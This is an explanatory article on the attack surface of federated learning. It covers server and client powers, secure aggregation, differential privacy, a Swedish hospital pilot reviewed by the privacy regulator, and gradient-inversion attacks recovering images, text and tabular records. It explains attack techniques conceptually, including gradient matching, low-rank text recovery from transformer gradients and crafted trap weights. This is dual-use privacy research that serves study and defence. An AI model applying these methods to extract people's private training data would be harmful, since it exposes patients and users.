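# The attack surface of federated learning: what servers and clients can exploit

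## How a federated round works and where it can be attacked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without those parties handing over the data. A central server sends the current model to the parties, called clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and returns only the resulting change to the model. The server combines these changes into a new model and starts again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. A keyboard learns to predict the next word best from what people really type, which includes passwords and private messages. Google has since used the method in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple has used it in its own keyboard and in "Hey Siri". Groups of hospitals, insurers and drug companies have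 also used it for data they cannot pool.

A model here is a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures the model's error on the examples. For each weight, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises, and a training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

Keeping raw data on the client's device is a real gain, but clients still have to place some trust in the server, as McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start. In their example, the model's input is a count of the words a user has typed. The gradient is then non-zero only at the weights for those words, so anyone who holds the update can tell which words the user typed. They correctly note that an update never contains more information than the data behind it, but that limit still allows an update to reveal a great deal.

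### One round

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) sets out a template that most systems follow. The server first selects a cohort for the round by sampling from the clients that meet its conditions. Phones, for instance, might be eligible only when they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The server then broadcasts the current weights and a training program to the cohort. Each client runs the program on its own data and uploads the result, called its update. Finally, the server aggregates the updates by adding or averaging them, and applies the outcome to the global model. It often drops the slowest clients once enough of the others have reported.

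A round on phones typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices from a population of a million or more. Training a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, or one to ten days in total.

### FedSGD and FedAvg

The two basic schemes differ in how much work a client does before it reports. In FedSGD, client $k$ takes the weights $w_t$ it has just received and computes $g_k$, the average gradient over all of its $n_k$ examples. The server combines the gradients, giving more weight to clients with more data:

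$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in the whole cohort and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of the step. In FedAvg each client takes many steps on its own copy, ends up with weights $w^k_{t+1}$, and reports how far it has travelled:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$$

McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as a weighted average of the clients' finished models, which is equivalent because the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one. Each client takes $E\,n_k/B$ local steps, where $E$ is the number of passes over its data and $B$ is the batch size. A client with 600 examples that makes 20 passes in batches of 50 takes 240 steps. With a single pass and all the data in one batch, it takes one step, and FedAvg becomes FedSGD.

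The broadcast gives every client the same starting weights, which makes it possible to average their separately trained models into a useful one. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two digit-recognition models, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the models had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did much better on the full training set than either model alone. Averaging cut the number of rounds 10- to 100-fold compared with FedSGD-style training, which matters because communication is the main bottleneck when the clients are phones.

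FedAvg remains the default aggregation algorithm. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) ranks it as the most used, and all fourteen platforms listed in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) support it. Attack research doesn't always assume FedAvg, however. *No More Guessing* (2026), which presents an attack by a malicious server, assumes FedSGD with each client's full data in one batch. This makes the attack simpler because a FedSGD update is a gradient at weights the server knows, whereas a FedAvg update is only the end point of perhaps hundreds of steps.

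### Many phones or a few institutions

Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. Cross-device learning runs on up to ten billion phones or other small devices. Only a fraction are available at any moment, and 5% or more of the devices chosen for a round can be expected to drop out before it ends. The server does not address devices by name, and a given device will probably take part in a task only once. Cross-silo learning joins 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks. The server can address these clients by name, and they are almost always online and can take part in every round.

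An attacker's influence depends on the setting. One hostile phone among thousands may have little effect, while one hostile hospital among ten supplies a tenth of the updates in every round. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server picks 10% of clients at random each round, a particular client has a one in 100,000 chance of being picked for five given rounds in a row, yet several published attacks assume such steady participation. That assumption is realistic among institutions. Small cohorts also help a server that is trying to learn about individual clients, because an average over five clients hides each of them much less than an average over 5,000.

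### A round with one number

A toy example makes the powers of each side easier to see. Take a model that consists of a single number, currently 10. The cohort is A, B and C, who hold equally many examples and so count equally. Local training moves A's copy of the model to 12, B's to 14 and C's to 19. They return updates of +2, +4 and +9. The sum of the updates is 15, their mean is 5, and the new model is 10 + 5 = 15. (That the sum and the new model are both 15 is an accident of the numbers.)

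### What each side can exploit

Enthoven and Al-Ars (2020), in *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies*, sorted the weak points of a federated system by who can exploit them. They assume that up-to-date cryptography protects all traffic between server and clients, so an attacker must be an insider, either the server or one of the clients. Their one exception is the man in the middle, who poses as the server to a client or as a client to the server. They give this attacker the same powers as the server.

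Insiders in their account want either to extract private information from other clients or to make the model behave differently than intended. They can change the model's behaviour by planting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that particular inputs trigger), causing errors, or ruining the model altogether.

The table gives the paper's list of powers and illustrates each one with the toy round. The paper groups the first three server powers under one number.

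| Who | Exploitable point | In the toy round |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Adapt the model it sends to everyone | Broadcasts some other number than 10, one that makes the replies more revealing |
| Server | Send custom models to targeted clients | Sends 10 to A and B and a special value to C |
| Server | Determine and regulate who takes part | Replaces A and B with clients it controls |
| Server | Tell updates apart before aggregation | Sees that the +9 came from C |
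| Server | Know the aggregate | Knows the mean of 5 and the new model, 15 |
| Client | See the aggregate | C sees the model go from 10 to 15 and, if it knows that three clients took part, works out that A and B together sent 3 × 5 − 9 = 6 |
| Client | Manipulate its data and its training | C mislabels its examples, and ordinary training then yields a harmful update |
| Client | Manipulate its update | C sends +90 instead of +9, and the model lands on 42 |
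| Client | Influence its weight in aggregation | C claims twice as many examples as it has; the weights become ¼, ¼ and ½, and the model lands on 16 |

The client's last three powers all depend on the server being unable to check what the client does. As Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, the server controls neither a client's data nor the update that the client computes from them. In basic FedAvg, it also accepts the client's reported $n_k$ without verifying it. Enthoven and Al-Ars rank data poisoning below update poisoning because the server never sees the data, so a forged update can directly achieve whatever bad data can. This reasoning applies only to an attacker who controls the client's software, since someone who can only feed a phone misleading text cannot forge an update.

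The insider assumption leaves out several attacks described in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which follows a federated service from recruitment to release and finds threats at nearly every stage. Clients exaggerate their computing resources to get selected, attackers eavesdrop on the network or tamper with messages, participants lie about their costs to collect larger rewards, and users feed the finished model crafted inputs. None of these appear on the 2020 list. Leaving out the network seems reasonable, though, because encrypting a channel is routine engineering, which Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also take for granted, and encryption does nothing against the party at the other end.

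More recent work mostly fits the same list. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a proposal for verifiable aggregation, covers malicious servers that send out incorrect global models and malicious clients that compare successive global models. It also covers servers that drop or alter updates during aggregation. Enthoven and Al-Ars don't list this separately, although a server that falsifies the aggregate sends out an altered model in the next step.

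### Curious and malicious parties

Security research classifies insiders by whether they are willing to break the protocol. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party is also willing to depart from the protocol. Avent and colleagues apply both terms to servers and clients.

What an attacker can do depends on whether it follows the protocol. An honest-but-curious server can study individual updates and the aggregate, which is enough for gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training data from an update. Only a malicious server can tamper with the model or manipulate the selection of clients. An honest-but-curious client can only watch the global model change. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) considers an intermediate case,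 a server that follows the protocol except that it lies about which clients have dropped out.

Curious parties are harder to catch because their attacks are passive. Enthoven and Al-Ars note that a passive attack changes nothing in the system, so it leaves no trace and generally escapes detection, while an active attack disturbs the system and is in that sense detectable. Even then, someone has to check for the disturbance. *No More Guessing* assumes that clients trust the server and apply whatever weights it sends without verification, and the basic round gives them no reason to do otherwise.

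A malicious server can send one client a doctored model for one round, read the reply, and leave the real model untouched. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues rule out a malicious server in their discussion of poisoning, since a rational operator gains nothing by damaging its own model. That argument holds for attacks that damage the model, but it does not cover this one.

Enthoven and Al-Ars list the powers that come with each role. Avent and colleagues complement this list with a scheme for adversaries who try to corrupt a model, which describes how much of such a power a given attacker has. It covers whether the attacker alters data or updates, how well it can inspect the model, whether it can collude with others in the same round or across rounds, how often it takes part, and whether it can adapt as training goes on. For example, clients that see the aggregate don't all see it equally often.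 A phone that takes part in one intermediate round sees a version that soon goes stale, while a hospital may see every version.

Published attacks most often overstate their practical threat by assuming that too many compromised clients participate in a round. Chen and colleagues consider a system in which the server randomly picks ten of 100 clients each round. To be 99% sure of having at least four of the ten, an attacker must first compromise 71 of the 100. An attack that needs four of every ten selected clients may therefore be mathematically sound but pose little danger to a fleet of phones.

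### Hiding updates inside their sum

Of all the server's powers, the ability to tell updates apart is the easiest to give up, because FedAvg needs only the sum of the clients' weighted updates and the total number of examples. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that give the server only these sums. In the vocabulary example, the server would learn that somebody in the cohort had typed a certain word, but not who.

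The core of the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues is a trick with masks, random numbers that cancel out. Each pair of clients privately agrees on one. In the toy round let A and B agree on 7, A and C on 3, and B and C on 5. The client whose letter comes first adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it:

- A sends 2 + 7 + 3 = 12
- B sends 4 − 7 + 5 = 2
- C sends 9 − 3 − 5 = 1

The server adds 12, 2 and 1 to get 15, the true sum, because each mask was added once and subtracted once. The server can't work out the individual updates from these messages. If all three clients had an update of +5, with masks of 7, 0 and 4, they would have sent the same three numbers.

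With masks this small, a server could still make an educated guess. The real protocol prevents this by using whole numbers in a fixed range that wraps around like a clock face, and by drawing every mask uniformly from the entire range. Each message then looks like noise. The privacy of this basic version is mathematically perfect, meaning the server learns nothing beyond the sum no matter how long it computes.

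The practical conditions are less tidy. Phones usually can't talk to one another directly, so they have to agree on their masks through the server, and Bonawitz and colleagues concede that an actively malicious server could insert itself as a man in the middle at that point. Everyone also has to finish. If A goes silent after the masks are set, the messages from B and C add up to 3 instead of 13, and the full protocol needs extra machinery to clear away the leftover masks. The cost is tolerable. For 1,024 clients and a vector of about a million 16-bit values, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. (Trusted hardware, which shields a computation from the machine's own operator, is another route to the same end.)

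Secure aggregation doesn't limit the server's other powers. The server still writes the model, picks the cohort and learns the sum. If it controls A and B, it can subtract their combined 6 from the total of 15 to get C's update. Secure aggregation also keeps an honest server from noticing that C sent +90, because the server sees only the total. Avent and colleagues stress this tension between hiding updates and checking them.

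A given system may not have secure aggregation. By Chen and colleagues' count, five of the nine industrial platforms they examined do not offer it. This does not show how many deployed systems lack it, but it does suggest that the server can often still read individual updates.

### Differential privacy, and who adds the noise

Secure aggregation protects the computation of a sum but doesn't limit what the sum itself reveals, so even a perfectly protected sum can reveal information about the people whose data went into it. Differential privacy addresses this risk. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset.

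The formal definition compares two worlds. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of client data that are identical except that one of them lacks a single client's records. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta$$

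The server would therefore have been nearly as likely to observe the same thing without that client. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 lets the client's presence change a probability by a factor of about 1.1. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, and an $\varepsilon$ of 10 allows a factor of about 22,000, which by itself gives very little protection. The small number $\delta$ allows for rare failures. This version of the guarantee protects everything one client holds, which is stronger than protecting a single record, as many textbook versions do, because one phone may contribute thousands of messages.

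The guarantee comes from clipping, which shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size, and from random noise added to the sum of the clipped updates. With a limit of 5, the toy updates of 2, 4 and 9 become 2, 4 and 5, and their sum drops from 15 to 11. No client can shift the sum by more than 5. After adding noise with a standard deviation of 6, the published figure might be 8 or 17, which makes it hard to tell whether C took part but also makes the figure a poor estimate of 11. The method therefore needs large cohorts, where the same amount of noise is small relative to the sum.

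In the central version, the server does the clipping and adds noise once, after aggregation. This protects clients from each other and from whoever uses the model later, but not from the server, which sees their updates before the noise is added. At the other extreme, each client adds enough noise to protect itself before it sends anything. Clients then don't have to trust the server, but the sum contains more noise. If three clients each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 6, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 10.4. With 1,000 clients, the standard deviation is about 32 times that of the noise a trusted server would have added.

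*The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) proposes a scheme between these two. Each client adds only a share of the noise and then masks the result. If every client adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the sum over $n$ clients has a variance of about $n\sigma^2$. To reach the toy target of 36 (the square of 6), A, B and C each add noise with a variance of 12. One share alone, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, would do little to hide C's update, but the masks let the server see only the sum, which contains all the noise. Because masks work on whole numbers, the scheme rounds the updates and draws its noise from a whole-number version of the bell curve. In simulated training on handwritten characters and on posts from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, it essentially matched the accuracy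 of central noise with less than 16 bits per value.

Kairouz and colleagues state their guarantee in concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, a related measure that makes privacy loss easier to track over many rounds. With clipping limit $c$, and ignoring rounding, the privacy loss from one round is $c^2/(2n\sigma^2)$. For the toy round this is 25/72, or about 0.35, which in more familiar terms is an $\varepsilon$ of at most 4.3 with $\delta$ at one in 100,000. zCDP losses add across rounds, so a hundred such rounds would give a total of 35.

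In that formula, $n$ is the number of trustworthy clients only. If C skips its share, the noise variance falls from 36 to 24. If the server controls A and B, it can subtract their updates and their noise, leaving C's update protected only by C's own noise, which has variance 12. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the other clients in the cohort, which the server picks.

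## The server reads one client's update: the Swedish hospital pilot

In 2022 two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, set out to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. They wanted to train one model on both groups of patients, and chose federated learning largely so that neither provider would gain access to the other's records. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported the project. The partners took their plan to the Swedish privacy authority, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY), which was trying out a "regulatory sandbox", where it advises one project in a series of workshops and then publishes its reasoning.

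IMY concluded that the training might reveal one provider's patient data to the other. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) report in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that the project was not extended as a result, and they attribute IMY's concern to gradient inversion. However, IMY's own report describes two other attacks, both by the other hospital, not the server.

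### What IMY found

IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) describes a federation of two clients and one server. Each record covers one hospital stay and includes values such as sex, age and length of stay, as well as whether the patient came back within 30 days. In each round, the hospitals make an agreed number of passes over their own records before they send their weights to the server.

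According to the report, it appeared to be lawful for a provider to train on its own patients' data as a way of improving the quality of care. Combining the results, however, could amount to disclosing patient data to the other provider. Patient data in Swedish healthcare are generally secret, and IMY did not examine whether any exception applied, so it remained unclear whether the law allowed such a disclosure.

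In both attacks that IMY describes, one hospital uses the trained global model and its own records to learn about the other's patients. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacking hospital feeds the global model some of its own training records and some invented ones, then trains a second model to tell the two kinds apart by the global model's answers. It then applies the second model to other plausible records. Any record that the second model classifies as training data, and that isn't the attacker's own, presumably belongs to the other hospital. The attack only works if the two hospitals' patients are fairly similar.

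IMY describes model inversion as starting from a random record and changing its values until the global model predicts readmission with near certainty. IMY concludes that the resulting record was probably in the training data, which seems a weak inference. A model that has learned that old age and long stays raise the risk will give a high score to a very old patient with a very long stay, whether or not either hospital ever treated such a patient.

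The evidence was limited. The hospitals themselves told IMY about the risk, and estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work. The report contains no test of either attack, and the project used no real patient data. In its English summary, IMY called such an attack "possible, albeit cumbersome", and added that the conclusion does not apply to other forms of federated learning. IMY also saw a risk that a hospital's weights would carry personal data to the server, but it did not analyse who would be legally responsible for the server.

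IMY has since written more favorably about the technique, without reopening the case. IMY's *Integritet och ny teknik 2020–2024* (2025) lists federated analysis as a privacy-enhancing technology, because nobody has to share the data or gather them in one place, and urges the government to fund research on such technologies. IMY (2026) encouraged their use again in April, in a discussion of trusted execution environments.

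A government inquiry, *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (SOU, 2026), notes that the pilot's partners tested no other protective technology alongside federated learning, and that doing so might have changed IMY's conclusion. Valadi and colleagues cite the inquiry as a sign that the Swedish regulatory stance has softened. That is partly fair, but the inquiry also repeats IMY's point that a model may retain personal data, and for that reason it wants federated learning combined with other protections.

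### Guessing an input from its gradient

IMY asked what a hospital could learn from the combined model. The server has a better view, because it receives each hospital's weights separately. (In a federation of two, each hospital can also get the other's update by subtracting its own.) An honest-but-curious server could try gradient inversion, and the standard way to do that is gradient matching. Under FedSGD it works like this:

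1. The server makes up an input, usually random noise.
2. It feeds this input to the model that it sent out, and computes the gradient that a client with this input would have returned.
3. It measures the distance between that gradient and the one the client really returned.
4. It changes the input slightly so that the distance shrinks, and goes back to step 2. An attack on an image takes around 10,000 repetitions.

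If only one input could have produced the client's gradient, and the search finds it, the server has the client's data.

A small example shows why this can succeed. Suppose the hospitals' model multiplies a patient's age and length of stay by one weight each, adds a constant, and turns the result into a probability. For a single patient aged 68 who stayed 3 days, the gradient is a multiple of (68, 3, 1), where the 1 corresponds to the constant. The server first guesses a 50-year-old who stayed 10 days, which gives (50, 10, 1). It compares the two gradients by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them. Here the distance is 0.012. A guess of 65 years and 4 days reduces it to 0.00015, and the true values reduce it to zero. The server also has to know or guess whether the patient came back, because that determines the gradient's sign. With a model this simple, the server can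 skip the search and divide the first two numbers of the gradient by the third to get the age and length of stay.

Deep networks and images offer no such shortcut, so the server has to search. The usual objective is

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \left[1 - \frac{\langle g(x),\, g^* \rangle}{\lVert g(x) \rVert\, \lVert g^* \rVert}\right] + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(x)$$

Here $g^*$ is the client's gradient, $g(x)$ is the gradient for the guess $x$, and the bracketed term is the cosine distance between them. The last term is an image prior, which adds general knowledge about images that the gradient doesn't supply. $\mathrm{TV}(x)$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Photographs consist mostly of smooth areas, so this term steers the search away from noise, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

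Zhu and colleagues introduced gradient inversion in 2019 and demonstrated it on LeNet, a small early image network. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues added the total-variation prior and recovered larger images from ResNets, a much deeper family of networks. Most later attacks on images keep the same core objective but vary what else the attacker knows or controls.

### Current image models mostly resist

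Valadi and colleagues (revised 2026) tested whether gradient matching still works on current vision models. They gave the server nearly every advantage an honest-but-curious party can have. It sees each client's update separately and knows the correct labels, and in most tests the client takes one training step on one image.

The researchers also strengthened the attack so that a failure would be more informative. Many vision models contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values that pass through them. In training mode, these layers use the mean and variance of the current batch. In inference mode, used for the finished model, they use running averages from earlier training. Clients often return these running averages with their updates. By default, each new average is 90% the old average and 10% the current batch's value, so a server that knows the old average can work out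 the batch's value. For example, if the server sent a running mean of 2.0 and received 2.3, the batch mean was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5. The attack then favours images that reproduce both the batch statistics and the gradient.

On one version of ResNet-18, the change raised the structural similarity between reconstruction and original from 0.030 to 0.054, on a scale where 1 means identical. Both scores are very low, yet the reconstructions showed recognisable content, so the team also judged every result by eye.

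| Model | Conditions | What the server recovered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pre-activation | 16 small images, training mode | Recognisable content |
| ResNet-18, post-activation | 16 small images, training mode | Nothing meaningful |
| ResNet-18, post-activation | Inference mode | Recognisable content |
| Swin-T | One 224 × 224 image | Coarse structure and colours |
| Swin-T | Two 224 × 224 images | Almost pure noise |
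| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | One 224 × 224 image | Traces of colour at best |
| Swin-T and SwinV2-T, adapted to small images | One 32 × 32 image | Accurate reconstructions |

Small differences in architecture greatly affect how easily a model leaks. The two versions of ResNet-18 have the same depth, width and capacity, and differ only in whether normalisation comes before or after the main operation in each block. SwinV2-T resisted in its standard form but leaked once the team had adapted its first layers to small images. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about another with a similar architecture.

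A failed attack is also ambiguous, because the gradient may contain too little information or the search may have failed to find the image. Valadi and colleagues built a feasibility probe to help tell these apart. It needs the true image, so it is useful to auditors but not to attackers. The probe moves in a straight line from random noise to the true image. At regular points, it checks whether the next step towards the image reduces the gradient distance more than the best of ten random steps of the same length. Its score is the share of checks in which a random step does better. A score near 0 means the objective guides the search towards the image, while a score near 1 means it gives an attacker who starts from noise no useful direction. The probe takes about 4,000 gradient computations, roughly a tenth of the work of a single attack run.

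The probe was most informative on object detectors, models that locate and label the things in a picture. As far as the authors know, nobody had tried gradient inversion on these before. They tested three detectors, with one image per update. In training mode all three had high scores (YOLOv8-nano 0.97, DETR 0.91, RetinaNet 0.88), and the full attack recovered no objects from any of the detectors. In inference mode YOLOv8-nano's score fell to 0.00, and the attack produced faint but visible shapes. The attack still failed on RetinaNet, whose score fell to 0.68, and on DETR, whose score stayed at 0.91.

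The likely reason is the normalisation. In inference mode it uses fixed averages, but in training mode it depends on the image the attacker is trying to recover, which complicates the relation between image and gradient. YOLOv8 normally trains in training mode, so this vulnerability should rarely arise in practice. However, the team tested YOLOv8-nano only with random initial weights, and a trained model might behave differently.

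The probe can't certify that a model is vulnerable. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.01 on small images but still resisted the full attack, perhaps because many images produce nearly the same gradient. At 224 × 224 pixels, the probe scored every model zero, including the resistant ones, so it does not yet work at the resolution where an auditor would most want it.

Valadi and colleagues conclude that gradient matching is unlikely to reconstruct images in modern, performance-optimised configurations, even when the client trains on one image at a time. Swin-T is a partial exception, and the evidence comes from a single target image per setting. For the full-size images, they picked a target that Swin-T leaked easily, which may make the other models look more resistant than they are.

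The conclusion also applies only to vision. It excludes malicious servers, which can craft the weights they send out to make clients' data easier to extract, and attackers who use learned priors, meaning their own model of what the client's images look like. An earlier attack called GradViT used a pretrained network in this way and recovered 224 × 224 images from vision transformers. For hospitals, the most important exclusion is medical imaging. Common set-ups there, with small networks, low resolution and pre-activation designs, resemble the configurations that leaked, and the paper states that its conclusions should not be read as covering them.

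Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, the Swedish company behind the federated learning software framework FEDn. A sixth works at AI Sweden, which supported the hospital pilot. Both organisations gain if regulators come to see federated learning as safe. But the team strengthened the attack before reporting that it failed, and published its code in LeakPro, a project which AI Sweden says followed the IMY sandbox.

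### Text is easier to recover

The results for language models are more worrying. In 2024 Petrov and colleagues presented DAGER, an attack that lets an honest-but-curious server recover whole batches of text, word for word, from the gradient of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. DAGER uses a property of the transformer's linear layers instead of matching gradients.

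A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one by a list of $d$ numbers, its embedding. Let $Z$ be the table whose rows are the embeddings of all the tokens in a client's batch. One of the first things a transformer does is to multiply this table by a table of weights, $Q = ZW$. The gradient for those weights is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}$$

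where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the batch. If the batch has fewer tokens than $d$, those sums fill only part of the $d$-dimensional space, and the gradient has what mathematicians call low rank.

If each embedding has three numbers and the text has two tokens, each token is a point in three-dimensional space, and the gradient reveals the plane through both points and the origin. Hardly any other words in the vocabulary will lie on that plane, so the server can test each word separately and keep only those that do, without having to guess the whole text at once. With three tokens, the plane generally becomes the entire space, and the test no longer rules out any words.

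Discrete tokens help the attacker here because they come from a finite list, so the server can test each candidate and get a yes-or-no answer. A reconstructed image, by contrast, can be slightly wrong in endlessly many ways. But discrete tokens also make gradient matching harder, since the search usually ends at numbers that correspond to no word.

DAGER has two weaknesses. Long texts and large batches fill the embedding space. The smallest GPT-2 model has embeddings of 768 numbers, so 16 texts of 48 tokens can be enough to fill it. The yes-or-no test also fails when rounding or added noise pushes the true tokens slightly out of the subspace. Two attacks from 2026 each address one of these weaknesses.

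*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) deals mainly with large batches. A transformer's attention layers consist of several "heads", and each head's share of the gradient provides a separate clue about which tokens are present. The attack uses these clues to find likely tokens and builds candidate sentences from them, favouring fluent ones. It then selects the few sentences whose gradients best add up to the observed gradient. The tests covered GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B, with texts of up to 512 tokens. With long texts in batches of 16, SOMP recovered substantially more than DAGER and two older attacks, and it still produced meaningful text from batches of 128. In one example, DAGER repeats a sentence from a film review instead of recovering the next one, while SOMP gets both right.

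*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance. Its attack starts from arbitrary embeddings and moves them towards the subspace that the gradient reveals, so a little noise no longer makes it fail. The researchers tried it on Gemma-3-4B-IT, which generates text, and EmbeddingGemma-300M, which turns text into numerical representations for tasks such as search. Gemma-3-4B-IT reads from left to right, so the attack can recover one token after another, but in EmbeddingGemma-300M every token influences every other, so the attack has to find them all together.

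They report their results as ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a reconstruction shares with the original, in any order. On EmbeddingGemma, TIGER reached 60% with batches of up to 16 texts. On Gemma-3, it slightly outperformed DAGER when the gradients had no protection. When the team added the kind of noise used in differential privacy, DAGER's score fell to almost nothing, while TIGER's stayed above 70% up to a standard deviation of 0.001. A score of 60% or 70% is easily enough to show what a message is about, but it does not mean that that much of the text was recovered verbatim, since common words count as much as names and diagnoses. The test shows that a small amount of noise may not protect text. It does not show how the attack fares against a strong formal guarantee, because $\varepsilon$ cannot be worked out from the standard deviation without the clipping limit.

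Valadi and colleagues argue that gradient inversion has stagnated because gradients contain too little information, and they expect no great advances without new leakage channels. For text, the low-rank structure these attacks exploit is such a channel. The linear layers of a vision transformer have the same structure, but there is no finite vocabulary of image patches to check.

Both attacks on text assume, as DAGER does, that the server holds the gradient of one client's batch. With secure aggregation, the server would see only the sum of the clients' updates, and in a cohort of thousands that sum covers far more text than a batch of 128.

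### The hospitals' tables

The pilot's data were neither images nor text, and Valadi and colleagues say it remains open whether their conclusions apply to other kinds of data, but the structure of the records gives some indication.

Patient records, like text, take their values from short lists. Two sexes, 100 possible ages and 60 possible lengths of stay make 12,000 combinations, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Each additional variable multiplies the number of combinations, but a server could still rule out most of them as medically implausible.

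The low-rank structure helps very little here. An embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, while a record like the pilot's might have a few dozen. Once a hospital trains on more patients than the record has variables, the gradient of the first layer generally fills the whole space, so every possible record passes the test. The shortcut from the two-variable example, which recovers a single patient's record by division, also fails, because with 1,000 patients the server gets only three numbers that mix 2,000 unknown values. A larger network returns more numbers, so counting alone doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. But the hospitals also planned to send their weights after several passes over all their records, and such weights give the server much less information than a single gradient. It seems unlikely that an honest-but-curious server could have recovered individual patients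 from these updates. A hospital that reported after every few patients would run a much greater risk.

Even a firm result of that kind would not have addressed IMY's first concern, which was membership inference from the trained model, an attack that doesn't require reconstructing a record. Everyone in the training data had heart failure, so an attacker who learns that a particular person was included also learns that person's diagnosis. Secure aggregation doesn't help either, because the attacker works from the combined model, which both hospitals are supposed to have.

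Some of the remedies that IMY listed for further study fit this threat better. Simpler models and less training reduce how much a model can memorise about individual patients, and differential privacy limits what membership can reveal. IMY examined none of these remedies in the pilot. To find out whether they would have been enough, the hospitals would have had to attack their own model with and without the protections and count how often they identified a patient correctly.

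## The server crafts the model: exact recovery of records

The honest-but-curious server in the hospital case had no good way to separate a thousand patients' gradients once the hospital had averaged them. A malicious server can send weights designed to make that separation possible. The client loads them, computes an ordinary gradient and returns it. If the model's first layer has a suitable form, the server can then calculate the client's records exactly, without the gradual search that gradient matching requires.

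### Dividing one gradient by another

The suitable form is a fully connected layer followed by a ReLU, a common way to begin a network for tabular data. Each neuron in this layer multiplies every value in the record $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The ReLU passes the result on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise:

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

A neuron is active for a record if it passes something on. Let $c$ be the rate at which the loss changes with the sum $w \cdot x + b$. Raising the bias slightly raises the sum by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is $c$. Raising the first weight slightly raises the sum by that amount times the record's first value, so the gradient for that weight is $c\,x_1$, and likewise for the others. For an active neuron this gives

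$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = c\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = c, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial w}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial b} = x$$

For an inactive neuron both gradients are zero, and the record leaves no trace there.

If the record (3, 5) has a bias gradient of 0.2, its weight gradient is (0.6, 1.0), and dividing by 0.2 returns (3, 5). If a second record, (7, 1), activates the same neuron with the same bias gradient, the weight gradients add up to (2.0, 1.2) and the bias gradients to 0.4. The division then returns (5, 3), the average of the two records. The client holds no such record, so the attacker has to isolate single records.

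### Trap weights and staggered biases

Two groups first showed how a malicious server could recover exact records from large batches. Boenisch and colleagues proposed trap weights in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*. Half of a neuron's weights are positive, and the other half are negative and somewhat larger in magnitude, so most records produce a negative sum and leave the neuron inactive. With luck, exactly one record in the batch activates it.

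*Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) proves that this approach is limited, because a neuron can isolate a record only if a flat plane can separate it from all the others. A neuron therefore cannot isolate a record surrounded by others. If the records contained only ages, a neuron could isolate the youngest patient or the oldest, but nobody in between. Images, which have thousands of values each, can more often be separated this way than records in tables.

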